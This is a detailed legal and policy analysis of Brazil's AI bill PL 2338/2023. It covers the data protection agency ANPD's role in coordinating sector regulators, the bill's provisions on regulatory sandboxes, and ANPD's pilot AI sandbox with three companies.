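# Regulatory sandboxes in Brazil's AI bill (PL 2338/2023) and the coordinating role of the data protection agency, ANPD

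## The AI bill and the system of regulators that ANPD would coordinate

PL 2338/2023 is a Brazilian bill (PL stands for *projeto de lei*, draft law) that would set general rules for artificial intelligence. The Federal Senate passed it on 10 December 2024, and it went to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress. The bill sorts AI systems by risk. *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, a set of slides from the Chamber of Deputies, lists autonomous weapons as an example of what the bill would ban, and medical diagnosis and self-driving cars as examples of high-risk uses it would allow with extra duties. People affected by a high-risk system could ask for an explanation of its decision, contest the decision and have a human review it.

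The bill would bring Brazil's existing regulators for banking, health, telecommunications and other fields into a national system of AI regulation and governance, the SIA, rather than create a new AI regulator. The data protection agency, ANPD, would coordinate the system. The bill also provides for regulatory sandboxes, which are time-limited tests of an innovative product under a regulator's supervision. The regulator may set some rules aside for the test.

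ANPD enforces the LGPD, Law 13.709 of 2018, which governs what companies and public bodies may do with personal data. The law already covers some AI, because it lets people request a review of decisions made about them by a machine alone. ANPD can fine a company up to 2% of its revenue in Brazil, capped at 50 million reais per infringement. It began work in 2020 as the National Data Protection Authority, a small body inside the President's office. In 2022 it became an autarchy, a public body with its own legal personality, and in 2025 a regulatory agency, like the telecommunications regulator Anatel and the health regulator Anvisa. It kept the same initials in 2025, when *Autoridade* in its name became *Agência*. The Senate passed its version of the bill before that change, so the text uses the former name.

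### From the jurists' draft to the Senate vote

The AI bill began as a draft by a commission of jurists, which the Senate formed in 2022 to write a replacement for PL 21/2020, an earlier bill that set out principles and guidelines for AI. According to ANPD, whose director Miriam Wimmer sat on the commission, more than fifty experts spoke at the public hearings. The commission's final report ran to over 900 pages and included the draft, which the president of the Senate, Rodrigo Pacheco, introduced as PL 2338/2023 on 3 May 2023.

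In August 2023 the Senate created a temporary committee to examine the bills connected with the jurists' report. The committee's rapporteur, the member who writes its report and redrafts the bill, was Senator Eduardo Gomes. His draft of 24 April 2024 placed existing regulators under one coordinating body but left the Executive to designate that body. ANPD (2024) responded in May with its own proposals and said that Gomes's design converged with the hybrid system of regulation it had been advocating. DataGuidance's *Brazil* reported that the consolidated draft of 18 June designated ANPD as the competent authority, partly to reduce the difference in treatment between regulated sectors and unregulated ones that also use AI.

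The jurists designed the system before ANPD was chosen to coordinate it. That choice came late in the Senate's work, between Gomes's April and June drafts.

Gomes revised the text again in July, in November and twice in December. The committee adopted it on 5 December 2024 and the full Senate five days later. The floor vote was symbolic, meaning the chair declared the result without a roll call, so there is no tally. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*, the official record of the bill's progress, lists Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta as voting against. Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs* names only the first three, but the official record is better evidence of Malta's vote.

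### The delay in the Chamber

The Senate sent its text, which chose ANPD as coordinator, to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025 for review under article 65 of the Constitution. Under that article, if the Chamber amends the bill, including ANPD's role, the bill returns to the Senate, which accepts or rejects the changes.

The Chamber sent the bill to a special committee, with Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, wanted a committee vote by 9 June 2026 and a floor vote by the end of the month, according to PB Agora's *Hugo prevê votar regulamentação da IA até o final de junho* (2026). On 9 June, Motta ruled out a vote that week. Ribeiro was still writing his report, and Motta wanted agreement with the Senate first, according to O Dia's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento* (2026). By mid-July, Congress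 had postponed the vote until after the October general elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

*Marco Legal da IA deve avançar no Congresso após eleições* (Bitencourt, 2026) traces the delay to a quarrel between President Lula and the new president of the Senate, Davi Alcolumbre, after the Senate rejected Jorge Messias, Lula's nominee for the Supreme Federal Court. Motta saw no point in hurrying a bill that would need both men's support, so the delay seems to have had little to do with regulators or sandboxes. Lula and Alcolumbre reconciled shortly before the elections. A person close to the government told the reporters that the bill should now move, but one unnamed source from one side is weak evidence that it will.

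Ribeiro was still rapporteur in late August, when PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) covered his campaign. Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that on 1 October, three days before the first round of the election, the Chamber was still discussing the bill, with 37 other proposals attached to it. A separate government bill, PL 6237/2025, would restructure the system of regulators.

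The current legislature ends on 31 January 2027. If PL 2338/2023 is still pending then, it would survive, because the Chamber's rules of procedure shelve most unfinished bills at the end of a legislature but exempt those that came from the Senate. Its special committee would be dissolved, however, and the new Chamber would have to form another or take the bill straight to the floor.

### The members of the SIA

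Gomes's *Complementação de Voto* of 3 December 2024 sets out the SIA in a chapter that starts at article 45. The committee adopted a slightly later version on 5 December, but the articles on the regulators probably reached the Chamber much as Gomes had written them. The Senado Federal's list of accepted amendments for 5 December adds only amendment 157, which concerns online content, and the only wording changed on the Senate floor was in article 44, on a public database of high-risk systems.

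Article 45 gives the SIA four kinds of member. ANPD is the *competent authority*, which in the Senate text means the body that coordinates the system. The *sectoral authorities* are the existing regulators of particular fields, such as the Central Bank for banks and Anvisa for medicines and medical devices. The third member is CRIA, a permanent council for regulatory cooperation, which ANPD would coordinate to harmonise the work of the different regulators. The fourth, CECIA, is a committee of experts and scientists.

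A federal decree, not the article itself, would name the sectoral authorities and decide who sits on the council and the committee. This would give the President's office considerable influence over a system that ANPD would coordinate.

Companies would not be members of the SIA. Senator Laércio Oliveira proposed adding three representatives of business confederations, but Gomes rejected the proposal, arguing that the SIA exists to coordinate public bodies and does not represent economic sectors. Companies could still adopt codes of conduct and form self-regulatory associations outside the SIA.

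### ANPD's power over other regulators

How much authority ANPD has over the other regulators as coordinator depends mostly on article 46, which gives it ten powers. Some concern matters outside the system of regulators, such as representing Brazil in international AI bodies (under the Executive's direction) or receiving anonymous complaints. ANPD's powers to make rules define its position within the system.

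The clearest of these is the power to issue binding general norms on three subjects:

- the information about the use of AI systems that has to be public, and its form, with protection for trade secrets;
- the procedure and requirements for an algorithmic impact assessment, the study of a high-risk system's effects on people's rights that has to precede its release;
- the procedure for reporting serious incidents, especially ones that affect fundamental rights.

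On these subjects a sectoral authority could not act independently, but neither could ANPD, which would have to make the norms "in collaboration with" the other members of the SIA. Articles 45 to 48 do not define collaboration, so ANPD might need the other regulators' consent, or it might only need to hear them before deciding. If the Central Bank objected to a draft norm on incident reports, those articles would not settle whose position prevails.

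ANPD may also issue "general rules" on AI in the country, to support the sectoral bodies that write the specific ones. This second power is wider and vaguer, with no list of subjects. Article 48 requires sectoral authorities to observe the competent authority's general norms whenever they write specific rules, and it does not restrict that duty to the three subjects. Without article 48, the general rules would look like guidance, because the provision does not call them "binding".

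This can be read in two ways. On the narrow reading, only ANPD's norms on the three listed subjects bind other regulators, and the rest is advice. On the broad reading, any general rule from ANPD binds them. The broad reading fits the wording of article 48 better, but it makes the list almost redundant, and lawyers are usually reluctant to interpret a statute that way. Suppose ANPD issued a general rule on how much human supervision a high-risk system needs. Anvisa would have to base its rules for diagnostic software on that rule under the broad reading, but could choose whether to follow it under the narrow one.

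*Nota tecnica Sistema nacional de governanca e regulacao de IA* (2025), a legal opinion from the research and advocacy organisation Data Privacy Brasil, raises this difficulty in a question about how ANPD's power over unregulated activities fits with a power to set parameters that sectoral authorities must follow. In the redraft of the bill that the organisation proposed a month earlier, the chapter on the SIA takes up about 20 pages, roughly twice as many as the next longest chapter, according to the contents page (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025).

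ANPD's remaining powers over other regulators are weaker, and several lie outside article 46.

| Matter | ANPD's part | The sectoral authority's part |
|---|---|---|
| Division of work between regulators (art. 46) | Offers a regulatory agreement on procedures | Signs or declines |
| Bodies that certify AI systems (arts. 34 and 46) | Sets general criteria, issues general guidance, keeps the public register | Sets the specific criteria jointly with ANPD and may accredit bodies itself |
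| Codes of conduct within a sector (art. 40) | Sets the procedure for examining them and receives notice | Approves the codes |
| Public database of high-risk systems (art. 44) | Creates and maintains it | Collaborates, and may keep a database of its own |
| Sandboxes that a sectoral authority runs (art. 46) | Receives notice and may comment | Runs the test |

The agreements in the first row might be the most useful of these, since two regulators can use them to settle whatever the law leaves vague. However, they bind only regulators that choose to sign. In the last row, ANPD has only a right to be heard.

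Articles 45 to 48 do not let ANPD annul a sectoral authority's rule, hear appeals against its decisions or take a case away from it. They also provide no penalty for a regulator that ignores a binding norm. As coordinator, ANPD would write some of the common rules and convene discussion of the others, but the Central Bank and Anvisa would not be subordinate to it. This fits the first objective in article 45, which is to value and reinforce the powers of the sectoral authorities in harmony with ANPD's general powers.

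ANPD would coordinate CRIA, the cooperation council, but the council would also influence ANPD. Article 25 requires ANPD to start from CRIA's guidelines when it sets the general criteria for impact assessments.

### Where ANPD would regulate directly

ANPD has a different role in activities that have no regulator. Article 47 makes it the *residual regulator* for them, with full power to make rules for AI, supervise companies and punish them. Article 46 grants the same power in nearly the same words. Several senators tried to remove one or both provisions, but Gomes kept them, explaining that they fill a gap in jurisdiction and do not create an overlap.

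It is hard to say how much of the economy falls into the gap. The test is whether an activity has a "specific" sectoral regulator, and online retail has none. Software that screens job applicants is harder to classify, because the labour ministry inspects workplaces but does not regulate the recruitment business as the Central Bank regulates banks. Private schools answer to education authorities, but it is unclear whether those authorities count as regulators of the software the schools buy. The federal decree that lists the sectoral authorities would settle some of these cases in practice, and a short list would presumably leave ANPD responsible for many activities. Activities whose regulator is missing from the decree could still be in doubt, since article 47 depends on whether a regulator exists, not on whether the decree lists it.

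General-purpose systems, such as the models behind chatbots, don't belong to any single sector. Under Article 33, ANPD would decide with the other SIA members when developers of general-purpose and generative AI may have lighter duties or none. ANPD would also approve the codes of conduct for general-purpose AI. It might well be the most important Brazilian regulator for companies that develop such models.

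Article 46 also preserves ANPD's powers under the LGPD, which apply in every sector where a company handles personal data. If a bank used AI to decide who gets a loan, the Central Bank would write the specific AI rules and supervise the system, while ANPD's general norms would shape the impact assessment. If the bank misused customers' data to train the system, ANPD could act against it under the LGPD, without relying on the AI law. Where the LGPD already requires a data protection impact report, article 27 lets the company prepare it together with the AI impact assessment.

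### What stays with the sectoral authorities

Under article 48, each sectoral authority would keep its power to regulate, supervise and punish within its legal field, and that power would extend to AI. It would write the specific rules for its field, including those for high-risk uses. It would also supervise the safeguards around systems it classifies as high-risk, and could settle with a company to end an irregularity or a legal dispute. Companies would report serious incidents to it under article 42, and it could order them to reverse or limit the damage.

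On paper, ANPD handles general rules and the sectoral authorities handle specific ones. The division is less clear for particular duties, and incident reporting is a mild example. ANPD sets the procedure by binding norm, while the sectoral authority sets the deadline and the criteria for how serious an incident has to be to be reported. Most people would consider a deadline part of a procedure, but the bill separates the two, and careful regulators could work with that.

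The bill is less clear about who sets the rules for impact assessments. Under Article 25, ANPD sets the general criteria for an assessment and how often a company must update it, but the next paragraph of the same article has the sectoral authority regulate the criteria and the update frequency. Article 26 then has ANPD define, with the other members of the SIA, "general parameters" for the frequency of updates, with a new assessment at least whenever the system changes significantly. One can reconcile these provisions by treating the frequency ANPD sets as a minimum that sectoral authorities may raise, but the bill contains no such rule.

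The same thing happens with exemptions. A sectoral authority decides when an assessment may be more flexible, taking ANPD's general norms into account, and ANPD decides, in collaboration with the rest of the SIA, when it may be simplified. The difference between a flexible assessment and a simplified one is not obvious. A small company selling diagnostic software to hospitals might qualify for lighter treatment under Anvisa's rules but not under ANPD's, and would then depend on the two regulators having signed one of their agreements.

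## How the Senate text provides for AI sandboxes

Brazilian regulators can already run sandboxes under Complementary Law 182 of 2021, the legal framework for startups. The law covers innovative business models and experimental technologies, and a company needs temporary permission from a regulator to take part. Article 11 lets sector regulators suspend rules within their own competence, alone or together with other regulators. The regulator must establish how it will select participants, which rules it will suspend, and the duration and scope of the suspension.

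The law leaves the rest to each regulator. TCU, the federal audit court, observed that the law does not cover sandboxes in depth. The *Guia Referencial de Sandbox Regulatório* (2024), a handbook from the federal Attorney General's Office (AGU), sets out a nine-step procedure, from identifying the problem to deciding whether to change the rules. It recommends sandboxes for products that existing rules block or fail to cover. A company that only wants to know how the rules apply to it would do better with something simpler, such as a regulatory advice programme.

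*Sandboxes Regulatórios no Brasil* (Negreiros, Medeiros and Câmara, 2026) reports that seven of eleven federal regulatory agencies had adopted sandboxes by March 2026, up from three in 2024. The count comes from searching each agency's website for the word "sandbox", so it measures rules more than actual tests. None of the seven is a health agency. Places can also be scarce. In their first rounds, the Central Bank selected seven of 52 proposals and the securities regulator selected three of 33.

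The 2021 law is written for sector regulators, and ANPD does not clearly qualify because personal data is not a sector. In 2023 ANPD's legal office concluded that the agency had the legal basis it needed for its own pilot sandbox. The AI bill would remove the doubt by naming ANPD.

### What articles 55 to 57 add

The 2021 law permits sandboxes, but article 55 of Gomes's December 2024 text would require ANPD and the sectoral authorities to "promote and authorise" them for AI. These authorities could open a sandbox on their own initiative or for entities that apply and meet the requirements, including in partnership with the private sector.

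This duty is weaker than its wording suggests. Read literally, it obliges a regulator to admit every applicant that meets the requirements, but regulators would write many of those requirements. Articles 55 to 57 set no deadline for opening a sandbox, no minimum number of participants and no consequence for a regulator that fails to open one. A reluctant regulator could probably comply by running one very small programme.

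The test must run for a limited period, under a specific plan, before the system goes on the market or into service. The text does not set a maximum period or list what the plan must contain. Article 1 exempts research, testing and development before release from the AI law, except for testing in real conditions. An AI sandbox would therefore be useful mainly for tests that involve real patients, job applicants or customers, and would offer little to a company testing its model on stored data in a laboratory.

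That creates a difficulty, because article 4 defines market release as first making a system available to users, whether they pay or not. A trial in a working hospital could therefore count as release instead of coming before it. Regulators would presumably not count an authorised test as release, since article 55 would otherwise have little use, but the sandbox articles contain no such rule.

Under article 56, ANPD and the sectoral authorities would write the application procedures and could limit a test, stop it or issue recommendations. They would have to consider fundamental rights, the rights of affected consumers, and safety. Sectoral authorities would have to give priority access to small firms, startups and research institutions that meet the entry conditions. With seven places for 52 applicants, priority could decide who gets in, but the article does not specify whether this means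 reserved places, a faster queue or extra points in the selection. The duty to give priority would not apply to ANPD, though it could reduce regulatory costs for small firms.

Article 57 keeps participants liable, under the applicable legislation, for harm that the experiment causes to third parties. A regulator's permission would not be a defence against a claim for damages. The article requires no insurance or financial guarantee, and article 56 gives priority to startups, so an injured person could win in court against a company that has no money to pay.

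A company that breaks the AI law could also be banned from sandboxes, or restricted in taking part, for up to five years. Article 50 lists this penalty alongside warnings, fines and suspension of the system. Regulators could impose it on public bodies too, but could not fine them. The ban covers only sandboxes "provided for in this Law", so a banned company might still be able to apply for a test under the 2021 law. The article does not specify whether a ban from one regulator binds the others.

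### Changes from the 2023 bill

The bill that Pacheco introduced in May 2023 already had four articles on sandboxes, according to the text published by the Senado Federal. The Senate's redraft strengthened them in some respects and pared them back in others.

| Matter | 2023 bill | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises AI sandboxes | A competent authority that the Executive would name | ANPD and the sectoral authorities |
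| Strength of the provision | May authorise | Must promote and authorise |
| Who can start one | An applicant | An applicant or the regulator |
| Setting rules aside | No express power in the bill | Express power over rules within the regulator's competence |
| Content of the application | Innovation, expected benefits and a plan for the end of the authorisation | Left to regulation |
| Small firms, startups and research institutions | No priority | Priority access to sectoral authorities' sandboxes |
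| Personal data as a factor in limiting or stopping a test | Named | Not named |

The new power to set rules aside adds less than it appears to in the table, because its wording comes almost unchanged from article 11 of the 2021 law. The duty to open sandboxes and the priority for small firms are bigger changes.

The Senate text no longer requires a plan for what happens when the authorisation ends. Regulators could still require one in their own procedures, and they would have good reason to. For example, a hospital that has reorganised its emergency department around an experimental system needs to know whether the system will still run after the test. AGU also warns that participants should return to the full rules after the test, whether or not those rules have been amended, so that they don't keep an advantage over competitors.

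The Senate version may have dropped the reference to personal data through a drafting accident. The 2023 article ended with the "security and protection of the personal data" used in the test, and the Senate version stops after the word "protection". The LGPD would apply either way, but the omission is odd in a text that puts the data protection agency in charge of coordination.

The provisions on liability, the five-year ban and notice to the coordinating authority survived nearly intact.

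### The limits of the power to set rules aside

Article 55 lets regulators set aside *normas sob sua competência* ("norms within their competence"). This could mean only the rules that a regulator issued and could repeal, or any rule that it enforces, which would include parts of the AI law and, for ANPD, the LGPD.

The narrow reading is safer. An agency normally cannot excuse someone from an act of Congress unless Congress clearly permits it, and article 55 doesn't mention the statute's own obligations. For example, article 6 grants the right to an explanation, and article 7 lets ANPD regulate the deadlines and procedures for using it. Under this reading, ANPD could give a company in a sandbox 30 days to explain a decision instead of 15, if the 15-day limit came from ANPD's own rules, but it could not let the company refuse to explain.

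The SIA might be able to get around this by designing a simplified regime for companies in sandboxes. Article 1 requires it to create simplified regimes that relax obligations in the law itself, and innovation and research are among the grounds for doing so. But neither article 1 nor articles 55 to 57 explicitly link these regimes to sandboxes, so a company would want the regulation to make that link before relying on it.

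Under the narrow reading, a sandbox might offer mostly guidance in the first years of the law, because regulators can only suspend existing rules and would have issued few on AI. The exception would be where older rules stood in the way, as they often do in health or banking. AGU recommends something other than a sandbox when there are few rules to suspend.

### ANPD's right to comment

Under article 46, item VI, ANPD receives notice of a sectoral authority's sandbox and may comment on whether the test respects the law's purposes and principles, but it has no veto. The sectoral authority does not have to wait for the comment, answer it or publish it. The article also does not require notice before the test begins, so ANPD could learn of a sandbox after the first users had entered it. AGU's procedure is stricter on timing, because it puts consultation with other affected regulators before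 the drafting of the sandbox's rules.

ANPD would have more influence over tests that need relief from its own rules. A sectoral authority can relax only rules within its own competence, so it would need ANPD's agreement to relax an ANPD regulation. ANPD's refusal would work much like a veto, but only over relief from ANPD's rules.

### Two hypothetical tests

Two hypothetical cases show how the provisions would work together. The 2023 bill listed both uses as high-risk, and they are assumed here to remain so.

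Suppose a startup has built a system that ranks emergency department patients by urgency and wants to test it in one hospital for six months. If Anvisa has authority over the software as a medical device, it would authorise the test, and ANPD would receive notice and could comment. The two agencies could also run the sandbox together. None of the sandboxes that Negreiros and colleagues counted belongs to Anvisa, so it might have to write its procedures first.

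Anvisa could relax requirements in its own regulations, such as the evidence a company must submit before release. Only ANPD could relax its own rules on health data for the startup. On the narrow reading, neither agency could remove the patient's right to contest the ranking or to have a human review it, because the AI bill itself grants those rights.

If the system ranks a heart attack as a minor complaint and the patient suffers lasting damage, Article 57 leaves the startup exposed to a claim. If the patient counts as a consumer, the Consumer Protection Code generally makes a supplier liable for a defective service without proof of fault. The hospital might be liable too. Article 57 doesn't divide the cost between the startup and the hospital, so their contract and the general law would determine each one's share. Anvisa's approval would not transfer liability for the damage to Anvisa,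 although the patient might try a separate claim against the state for poor supervision.

Another company sells shops software that screens CVs and wants to test a new version on real applicants. Assuming no sectoral authority regulates recruitment, ANPD would authorise the test as residual regulator. Article 46, item VI, would not apply, because ANPD would be running the sandbox itself.

This case is simpler than the triage tool because ANPD could set aside its own AI and data protection rules in a single decision. It could not suspend labour law or the prohibition on discrimination, and labour inspectors could still act against an employer during the test. ANPD would approve the plan, supervise the test and keep the power to punish the company, and no other agency would have a right to be notified.

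If the software rejected qualified women because of a pattern in old hiring data, the applicants could claim against the software company and probably against the shops that used it. They are not the software company's customers, so the Civil Code may matter more than consumer law. The Civil Code normally requires fault, except for activities that are risky by nature, and a court would have to decide whether automated screening qualifies. The patient in the first case would probably find it easier to win in court.

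### When two regulators disagree

If, in the triage case, ANPD objects to how the startup handles patient records but Anvisa wants to continue, Anvisa may do so, because ANPD cannot overrule a sectoral authority. CRIA, the cooperation council, could discuss the dispute and suggest a solution. Its listed powers are to suggest actions, produce studies, hold debates and spread knowledge, and none of these would bind either agency.

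Before a joint test, the two agencies could sign a regulatory agreement on who decides what. Without one, they might turn to AGU, whose functions include mediation and conciliation. Articles 55 to 57 do not provide for that route, and a six-month test might end before the conciliation did.

ANPD could also act against the startup instead of the sandbox. Besides using its powers under the LGPD, it could audit a high-risk system under article 49 and take preventive measures against a company under article 50 when the harm might be irreparable. Anvisa's permission would not protect the startup from any of this. A dispute between the two agencies that the bill does not resolve could therefore end as an enforcement case against the company, which seems the worst way to settle it.

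### No protection from fines

Articles 55 to 57 do not protect participants from administrative fines. A company cannot breach a rule that the regulator has suspended, but every other obligation stays in force, with fines of up to 50 million reais per infringement under article 50. A company that followed the regulator's advice in good faith could still face a fine if the advice turned out to be wrong.

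Article 50 somewhat reduces the risk of punishment for sandbox participants. Regulators would have to consider good faith, cooperation and prompt correction when choosing a penalty, and a participant should do well on all three. ANPD and the sectoral authorities could also resolve irregularities or legal uncertainty through a formal commitment with a company in an administrative case. But both provisions depend on the regulator's judgement in each case. A cautious lawyer might still advise a client not to join, because participants would reveal every mistake to the regulator without any assurance about penalties.

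Under article 57(12) of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, sandbox participants remain liable for harm to third parties, but authorities may not fine them for breaches of the Act if they keep to the sandbox plan and its conditions and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. The ban on fines also covers breaches of other laws if the authorities responsible for those laws actively took part in supervising the system and gave guidance on compliance. If the triage test took place under these rules, the startup would have a strong reason to involve the data protection authority from the start. Under the Senate text, it has no comparable incentive unless it needs ANPD to relax a rule.

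The Brazilian provision on liability closely follows a sentence in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act. Neither text includes protection from fines, which EU legislators later added to the Act.

As a second form of relief, Article 59 of the EU Act lets a sandbox participant reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose to develop an AI system that serves a substantial public interest in certain areas, including health. The participant must keep the data in an isolated environment, must not let the processing lead to decisions that affect the people concerned, and must delete the data afterwards. The triage startup might be able to train its system on old hospital records this way, but the hiring company could not, because recruitment is not one of the permitted areas. Articles 55 to 57 of the Senate text have no equivalent, so both companies would need a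 legal basis in the LGPD.

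## ANPD's sandbox pilot as preparation for the bill's duties

ANPD has been working on its own sandbox since May 2023, the month Pacheco introduced the AI bill. Wimmer (2024), in *Voto nº 28/2024/DIR-MW/CD*, traces the project to a partnership ANPD signed that month with CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. CAF had already developed a method for sandboxes in the region, and ANPD had never run one. On 2 October 2023, ANPD opened a public consultation on a pilot for AI systems that process personal data, and it later extended the deadline from 1 November to 1 December.

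The pilot mainly concerns algorithmic transparency, which here means giving people clear information about how an AI system reaches its results. Article 20 of the LGPD already lets a person ask which criteria and procedures were used in an automated decision. Guedes, Moraes and colleagues (2023) pointed out in the consultation document, *Sandbox Regulatório de Inteligência Artificial e Proteção de Dados no Brasil*, that this right is limited because it covers only decisions that a machine makes alone, the person has to ask, and the company may withhold trade secrets. They wanted to find out how the right would work for generative AI, which no transparency sandbox anywhere had yet included.

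### What ANPD said about the bill

Guedes and colleagues gave three reasons for the pilot. ANPD could watch how AI systems use personal data, policymakers would get evidence about advanced systems, and the project "reinforces ANPD's role as the potential central authority for AI regulation in Brazil". When they wrote this, the bill left the choice of authority to the Executive, and the Senate draft that named ANPD was still eight months away, so the pilot was partly a bid for the role.

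Guedes and colleagues also proposed using the sandbox to explore how the bill would fit together with the LGPD. The 2023 version of the bill gave people rights to information about an AI system (article 7), an explanation of its decision (article 8) and human intervention (article 10), which overlap with article 20 of the LGPD. Exploring this overlap may be the most direct preparation the pilot offers, since the Senate text lets ANPD regulate the deadlines and procedures for explanations.

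In later documents ANPD tied the pilot to its own rules. In May 2024 its technology and research unit proposed using the tests as evidence for item 17 of the agency's 2023–24 regulatory agenda, which covers AI and the review of automated decisions. ANPD must analyse a rule's likely effects before issuing it, and the pilot would supply reports for that analysis during the tests and a final evaluation afterwards. The same evidence would support a future ANPD regulation on sandboxes.

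In Advocacia-Geral da União's *Parecer n. 00034/2024/GAB/PFE/ANPD/PGF/AGU* (2024), the lawyers who advise ANPD accepted this plan. They concluded that the agency could start with a call for participants, without first writing a regulation, because the pilot would collect evidence and would not suspend any rules. They mentioned the AI bill only in quotations from the consultation document.

Wimmer, who reported on the pilot to ANPD's board, signed her vote on 2 January 2025. The Senate had already passed its version of the AI bill, but her vote does not mention the bill. She justified the pilot by citing the LGPD, the 2021 startup law and ANPD's regulatory agenda.

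TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) presents the sandbox as ANPD's response to the missing AI law. This interpretation fits the situation in 2026 better than the pilot's origin in May 2023, when the AI bill had not yet been delayed. ANPD claimed in 2023 that the pilot supported its case to become the AI regulator, but the pilot's formal purpose has been to prepare rules under a law ANPD already enforces.

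### Choosing the participants

All three directors who took part in the board's vote on 6 and 7 January 2025 approved the call, according to ANPD's *Ata de Circuito Deliberativo nº 1/2025* (2025) and the votes attached to Wimmer's. The programme would last twenty months and take up to three participants. ANPD issued the call on 27 June 2025 and published the final result on 14 October, according to *National Data Protection Authority published results of regulatory sandbox on artificial intelligence*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation.

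Applicants needed an innovative AI project that used personal data and promoted algorithmic transparency. Generative AI projects, public bodies and startups would receive extra points. ANPD would not provide money or technical resources.

Wimmer made it easier to apply by extending the application period from 15 to 45 days and removing a requirement for declarations about the personal records of directors and controlling partners. ANPD's staff had copied that requirement from the sandboxes of the insurance and land transport regulators without explaining its purpose.

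ANPD's *Resultado final do Edital nº 2/20025* (2025) lists six approved applicants, all of them companies, although the sandbox was open to both the public and private sectors. In the consultation, 64 of the 69 people and organisations who answered the question had wanted it open to both.

| Place | Company | Score | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Metatext | 17.24 | Selected |
| 2 | Synapse | 16.33 | Selected |
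| 3 | IA Greenworld | 14.10 | Selected |
| 4 | Prevvine | 14.00 | Approved, no place |
| 5 | Optimize TI | 10.00 | Approved, no place |
| 6 | SIAO | 9.15 | Approved, no place |

By the time the tests began, Prevvine had replaced IA Greenworld. ANPD did not explain the change in its reports on the tests. Prevvine was next in the ranking, a tenth of a point behind, so IA Greenworld probably withdrew or failed to meet a later requirement.

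### The three products

Metatext makes Guardion.AI, a security platform that controls risks in generative AI and autonomous agents. Synapse's project, Trajetto, uses real-time data to manage passenger flow in rail transport. Prevvine makes STAIDOC, a set of medical AI tools built on language models adapted to Brazil.

ANPD's *1º Relatório Parcial de Monitoramento*, the first monitoring report, describes what each product's tests will examine. Metatext's test will mainly examine how transparent the tool is and whether bank customers' data remain anonymous during processing. ANPD narrowed the scope of this test so that the company could take part. Synapse has shared its main algorithms, its method for replacing identifying details with codes, and the security specifications of its database. Its data go to the University of São Paulo (USP) through a private connection at agreed times, and the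 university has reserved one computer for the tests.

Five health professionals in different parts of Brazil will test Prevvine's product by writing 30 prompts each. They will use HarpIA, an open-source tool from USP that records the prompts, the answers and the evaluators' judgements. A test with 150 prompts could reveal common faults in the answers but could easily miss a rare and dangerous one.

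### Six cycles of testing

USP's Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning designed the testing method, and ANPD's sandbox commission validated it. ANPD's *Metodologia de Testagem* divides the work into six cycles. The first is preparatory. Each of the other five has three phases:

- Before the test, the company describes its system, its data flows and how mature the technology is, on a scale of one to nine. The team also maps the other regulators involved and the company's transparency measures.
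- During the test, the team runs trials suited to the product, applies UNESCO's ethical framework for AI and places the risks on a map by probability and impact. ANPD comments on the results.
- After the test, ANPD and the company record what they learned, update the plan for ending the project and revise the criteria for the next cycle.

The team compares what a company declares with its documents, technical records and test results. If the company promised a safeguard, the reviewers must record whether it is in place, under way, only planned or unproven. The company must not update its model, prompts or data flows during tests with HarpIA, because a change would make the results impossible to compare. If an update is unavoidable, the team may have to repeat the test.

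ANPD wants consolidated regulatory suggestions by the end of the sixth cycle. If the twenty months run from the call for participants, as Guedes and colleagues had planned, the programme would end in February 2027. Before then, ANPD can use the interim reports in its impact analysis, but a sandbox regulation based on the final evaluation looks unlikely before 2027.

### What the first cycle found

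The first cycle began on 18 March 2026, almost three years after the partnership with CAF, and its last listed meeting is on 23 April. The companies and USP agreed on forms, set up connections and planned the later cycles, but the cycle included no full tests. Connecting Prevvine's system to HarpIA took three rounds of adjustments, and ANPD considered Prevvine's preparatory goal met.

The findings are provisional, and ANPD warns that they are not conclusions about whether the products comply with the law. For Prevvine, the team wants to look further at whether users can trace the information in an answer to its source and whether the language suits different audiences. Synapse needs to provide more evidence about its data governance, risks and security. The team had not settled on a testing method for Metatext because it still lacked details of the model's architecture and of how the company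 anonymizes the data.

Metatext had the highest score in the selection but was the least ready of the three for testing. ANPD does not say why Metatext's original scope was unworkable. The case suggests that a strong application does not reliably show that a product is ready to test. AGU's lawyers had raised a related concern about the draft call, which let companies simply declare that they had the technical and financial means. The lawyers recommended asking for proof, but the version Wimmer put to the board still relied on a declaration.

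Running the first sandbox cycle also exposed a few small administrative problems. Companies were emailing documents to the USP coordinator's university address when they should have kept them on a shared platform. ANPD also saw a need for a protocol on synthetic data, artificial records used in place of real people's data.

### Selecting and supervising tests

The pilot has given ANPD practice in selecting participants. The Senate text would require ANPD to write application procedures, and it can now draw on the pilot's call, scoring criteria and completed competition. ANPD also gave startups extra points, although the bill's duty to prioritize small firms and startups would apply only to sectoral authorities.

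ANPD may need to reconsider some choices if it opens larger sandboxes, such as letting the commission that scores applications also decide appeals against its own preliminary result. AGU's lawyers had recommended that someone else decide appeals. The draft that reached Wimmer assigned them to the commission's president, and Wimmer changed it so that the whole commission decides.

The sandbox plan is probably the most reusable product of the pilot so far. Article 55 of the bill requires a specific plan for each test but doesn't list its contents. ANPD has a template with seven sections, including the test schedule, risks, measures of success, trade secrets and transparency. A company's declarations in the plan become binding once the commission approves it. The template also requires an exit plan, a requirement the Senate dropped from the bill. The exit plan must cover what happens to personal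 data after the project and how the company will protect the people concerned.

ANPD has less experience of supervision, because the first cycle was preparatory. USP is also doing much of the practical work. The methodology lists thirteen people from the university's centre, alongside a two-person supervision team and a six-member sandbox commission at ANPD. Using outside specialists is sensible, but ANPD would need to keep the partnership or build a similar team before it could run several AI sandboxes at once.

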